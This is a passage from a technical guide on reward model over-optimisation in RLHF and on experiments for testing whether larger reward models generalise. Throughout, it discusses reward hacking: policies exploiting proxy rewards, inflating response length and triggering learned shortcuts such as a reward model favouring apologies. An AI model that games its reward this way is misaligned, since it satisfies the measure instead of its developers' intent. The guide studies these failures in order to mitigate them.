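Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, so a limit found with one method should not be used for the other.

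A limit can also be too strict. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the number of comparisons M. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, then a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most

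σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this maximum. The table shows this threshold value of K for three cases, along with the n at which best-of-n sampling would reach it.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevant fraction (p) | KL limit | Responses (n) | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.3 | about 550 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 7.6 | about 5,400 | 3.9σ |
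| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 | about 56 | 2.5σ |

Ten times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain by only a fifth. The fraction p measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, so narrow data probably need a lower limit, as in the last row. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so these numbers can't be used directly to set the limit.

The formula does not include the number of parameters because it assumes that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, comparisons provide no information about a response that nobody compared, whereas a pre-trained reward model can generalise from comparisons of similar responses.

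Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, the peak gold score rose in line with √(log M) at all three proxy sizes, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000 as the data grew. More varied prompts may therefore explain part of the improvement.

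### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

New comparisons on the policy's latest responses bring those responses back into the training distribution. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

βd·log k

Two rounds add 0.69βd compared with one, and doubling that gain takes four rounds. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Additional rounds do not improve the α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with ordinary random error.

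*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four such rounds, mostly with proxies of 70 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. After one round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Training on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size, also did much better than a single round, so the benefit did not come only from more data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

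Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million throughout. The difference was largest when the policy trained against a combination of reward models from all the rounds.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and going back to the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover if it had already over-optimised, even with a better reward model, partly because its responses had become less varied.

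*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the policy's hidden states. Over-optimised responses had clearly different hidden states from normal ones. In one case, the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Hidden states can show that the responses have changed, but someone still has to judge whether the new ones are better. If the developer collects those judgements only on the original narrow prompts, the reward model still has to extrapolate to all other prompts.

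## Testing whether a larger reward model generalises better

Published comparisons of reward model sizes used other preference data and test inputs, so a developer with a narrow dataset needs to run their own experiment. The developer should train reward models of several sizes on the same preference data, then test them first on fixed pairs and then with the selection procedure that will be used in practice.

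### Training the models

The first step is to use the same preference data, in the same amount, for every model size, because the effect of more data can be mistaken for an effect of model size. Shen and colleagues, for example, found that each doubling of the SafeRLHF data raised held-out accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average.

The test then needs at least three model sizes from one family, all at the same stage of post-training (the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant). For *RewardBench 2*, Ai2 trained several versions of Llama as reward models on the same preference data. The raw 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.9 on the benchmark and the post-trained one scored 72.8. Moving to the post-trained 70-billion-parameter version added another 3.3 points. Comparing a small raw model with a large post-trained one would therefore mostly measure the effect of post-training.

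Researchers should tune the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size. Ai2 did most of its tuning on 8-billion-parameter models and reused the best settings at 70 billion, which saves money but may understate the benefit of size. Researchers should also train each size with at least three random seeds.

The training loss and accuracy of each model show whether it interpolates. If only the larger ones do, the comparison crosses the interpolation threshold, near which the theory predicts a peak in error. If none do, a gain from size may be real, but it isn't evidence for theorems about interpolating models.

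A second comparison that keeps one base model and varies the LoRA rank would separate the effect of the number of trained parameters from the effect of the base model's pre-training.

### Choosing the validation set

The obvious validation set for tuning, held-out pairs from the training distribution, can be a poor choice, as Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) show in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*. They studied eight prediction tasks on tabular data (data in rows and columns), with up to about ten million training examples. To predict flight delays, they trained on data from 2016–2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. They also held out random rows from the training period as an in-distribution control.

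The first experiment varied the width of simple neural networks, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. When validation and test data both came from the training distribution, wider networks did better on almost all the tasks, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On the shifted data, widening the networks beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little or no consistent gain on most tasks.

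They then tuned the same kind of network with each validation set in turn. Up to about a million training examples, the choice usually made little difference to OOD accuracy. With more examples, on three tasks, networks tuned on in-distribution data kept improving in distribution while getting worse on later data. Networks tuned on shifted data generally held steady or improved.

Few preference datasets have a million comparisons, and the networks tested were not language models, so the threshold may not carry over to reward models. The remedy still needs few enough examples to be practical. In a further experiment with stronger shifts, networks tuned on 5,000 shifted examples did about as well as those tuned on 40,000. A developer should label some pairs from the new inputs for tuning and keep a separate set for the final test.

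*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting OOD accuracy from a model's own outputs, without OOD labels, on 29 shifted datasets. One method sets a confidence threshold on validation data, then takes the share of new predictions above it as the predicted accuracy. Many of the methods ranked models well on artificially corrupted images. But the average rank correlation between predicted and true performance was only 0.06 on Waterbirds and 0.04 on CelebA, where a spurious feature misleads the classifiers. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were confidently wrong on these two datasets.

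They also conclude that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict, because most of the methods did worse on the image transformer ViT-B/16 than on the smaller ResNet-50. This comparison covers one dataset and two architectures that differ in more than size. I would not rely heavily on it alone, but together with the failures on spurious features, it favours paying for labels.

### Test sets that change one thing at a time

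Held-out pairs from the training distribution give the baseline. Each further test set should change one property and keep the rest as they were:

- prompts on new topics, with the same responding models and raters
- responses from a new model, ideally the policy that the reward model will score, with that model writing both responses in each pair
- labels from a new group of raters
- pairs in which the better response is the shorter one as often as the longer one

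The new raters should also label some pairs that the original raters have judged. If the two groups disagree on 20% of these pairs, a reward model of any size that perfectly reproduces the original raters' labels will match only 80% of the new ones.

The length test needs separate accuracy scores for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A model that always picks the longer response scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, which an average of 50% would hide.

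### How many pairs to test

A reward model with 70% accuracy on 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

If two models with this accuracy are tested on different sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single model's accuracy, or about 2 points. Doubling a model's size typically adds 0.5 to 2.5 points, so such a test would miss most real gains.

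Scoring both models on the same pairs makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. Suppose exactly one model is right on 15% of 1,000 pairs. The standard error is then about √(0.15/1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. If the larger model is right on 85 of these pairs and the smaller one on 65, the gain is 2 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,900 pairs. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 12,000.

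More test pairs don't remove the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the summarisation reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, this variation adds a standard error of about 1.1 points to the difference between two sizes with one run per size, or about 0.65 points with three.

The lowest group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. With 100 pairs per group, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 4.6 points. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 63% by chance. It is safer to identify the worst group on half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half.

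### Testing under selection

The policy then writes 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts. Each reward model selects its highest-scoring response from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and a judge compares the larger model's selection with the smaller model's wherever they differ. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points.

People are the best judges if the budget allows. A language model can replace them if it was trained from a different base model and on different preference data than the reward models, which makes shared errors less likely. It should judge each pair in both orders, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

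### What the results mean

If the larger model scores higher than the smaller one on every test set and keeps its lead at 64 responses, it generalises better in the sense that matters to the developer, even if it has no extra effective robustness.

If the larger model improves only in distribution, that suggests the extra capacity went into fitting details of the narrow data. Tuning its settings on in-distribution pairs could also produce this result, so the larger model shouldn't be rejected until its settings have been tuned on shifted validation data. If that doesn't help, more varied comparisons are probably a better use of the money.

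A larger reward model can have higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on its worst group. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 72% to 74%, while accuracy on pairs whose better response is shorter falls from 58% to 50%. The larger model is relying more on length, and this weakness will matter more than it did in the average once a policy learns to write longer responses. The developer should collect more comparisons in which the shorter response is better before using the larger model.

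A larger reward model's gain on fixed pairs sometimes shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because the model still overrates some rare responses. Selecting from fewer candidates or collecting new comparisons on the responses the model picked may preserve the gain.

### RewardBench 2 and RMGAP

Public benchmarks cost much less than new labels, but they cover only some of these shifts. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not been released before. In the first five areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

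The best model in the benchmark's paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, averaged 84.1. Its weakest area was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where it scored 66.3. That area has only 160 prompts, so the standard error is nearly 4 points, which is too large for us to detect the effect of doubling the model's size once.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead test whether a reward model can adapt to what the user asks for. Each of the 1,097 instances has four responses to one task, written in different styles, for example formal and terse or casual and detailed. For each response, language models then wrote a prompt that only that response suits, plus two paraphrases of the prompt.

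Under this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt, for example by always favouring the longest response, picks the right one exactly 25% of the time. The best of 24 models scored 49.3%, and the highest accuracy on pairs was 70.0%. The table compares four 8-billion-parameter models on both benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 84.1 | 46.6 |
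| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 78.4 | 49.2 |
| URM (Llama) | 73.9 | 45.3 |
| Older Skywork model (Llama) | 73.1 | 42.1 |

The top two models change places, and a spread of 11 points on one benchmark becomes 7 on the other.

RMGAP offers only indirect evidence on size, because Zhou and Li did not compare trained reward models of different sizes. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the four responses, did about as well as the Qwen3-based Skywork model. But it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Zhou and Li also did not test whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

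### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-n selection fairly well. Ai2 used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The models varied widely in quality, however, so the correlation may be much weaker among a few good models of different sizes.

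Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict. In Ai2's runs with 17 reward models, very low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored highly. They also dropped when the two were trained on different kinds of prompts. The best reward models for a size comparison are therefore usually those from the policy's own model family.

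Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly in other experiments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and policy quality among top reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences of individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. The correlations for two other personalised benchmarks were only 0.03 to 0.14.

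In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and measured the policies' improvement with a separate reward model. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their explanation is that accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, but an error does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes the response involved, or if that response still scores below the policy's average.

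Some errors even help. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, a response gains ground at a rate proportional to

its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so training initially reinforces the mediocre response about 90 times as strongly as the best one, and the policy can get stuck on it. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses scoring below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the results better, though still not well.

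A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models with almost equal accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, 87.9% for one with 14 billion parameters and 88.5% for one with 32 billion. The same policy improved when trained with the smaller model and collapsed when trained with the larger. For 37% of its correct verdicts on those pairs, the larger model gave a faulty reason, such as praising the formatting of a response whose real merit was empathy. The smaller model did so for 20%.

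Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. An ordinary reward model gives no reasons to check, so it has to be tested instead on pairs where a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the better response.

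A larger reward model can still help in reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes policies trained with reward models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the largest did best on the chat benchmark ArenaHard after a correction for style, and had about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter model, response length stayed much more stable. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore finish with a short training run for each size of reward model, tracking response length and the independent judge's verdicts as well as the reward.
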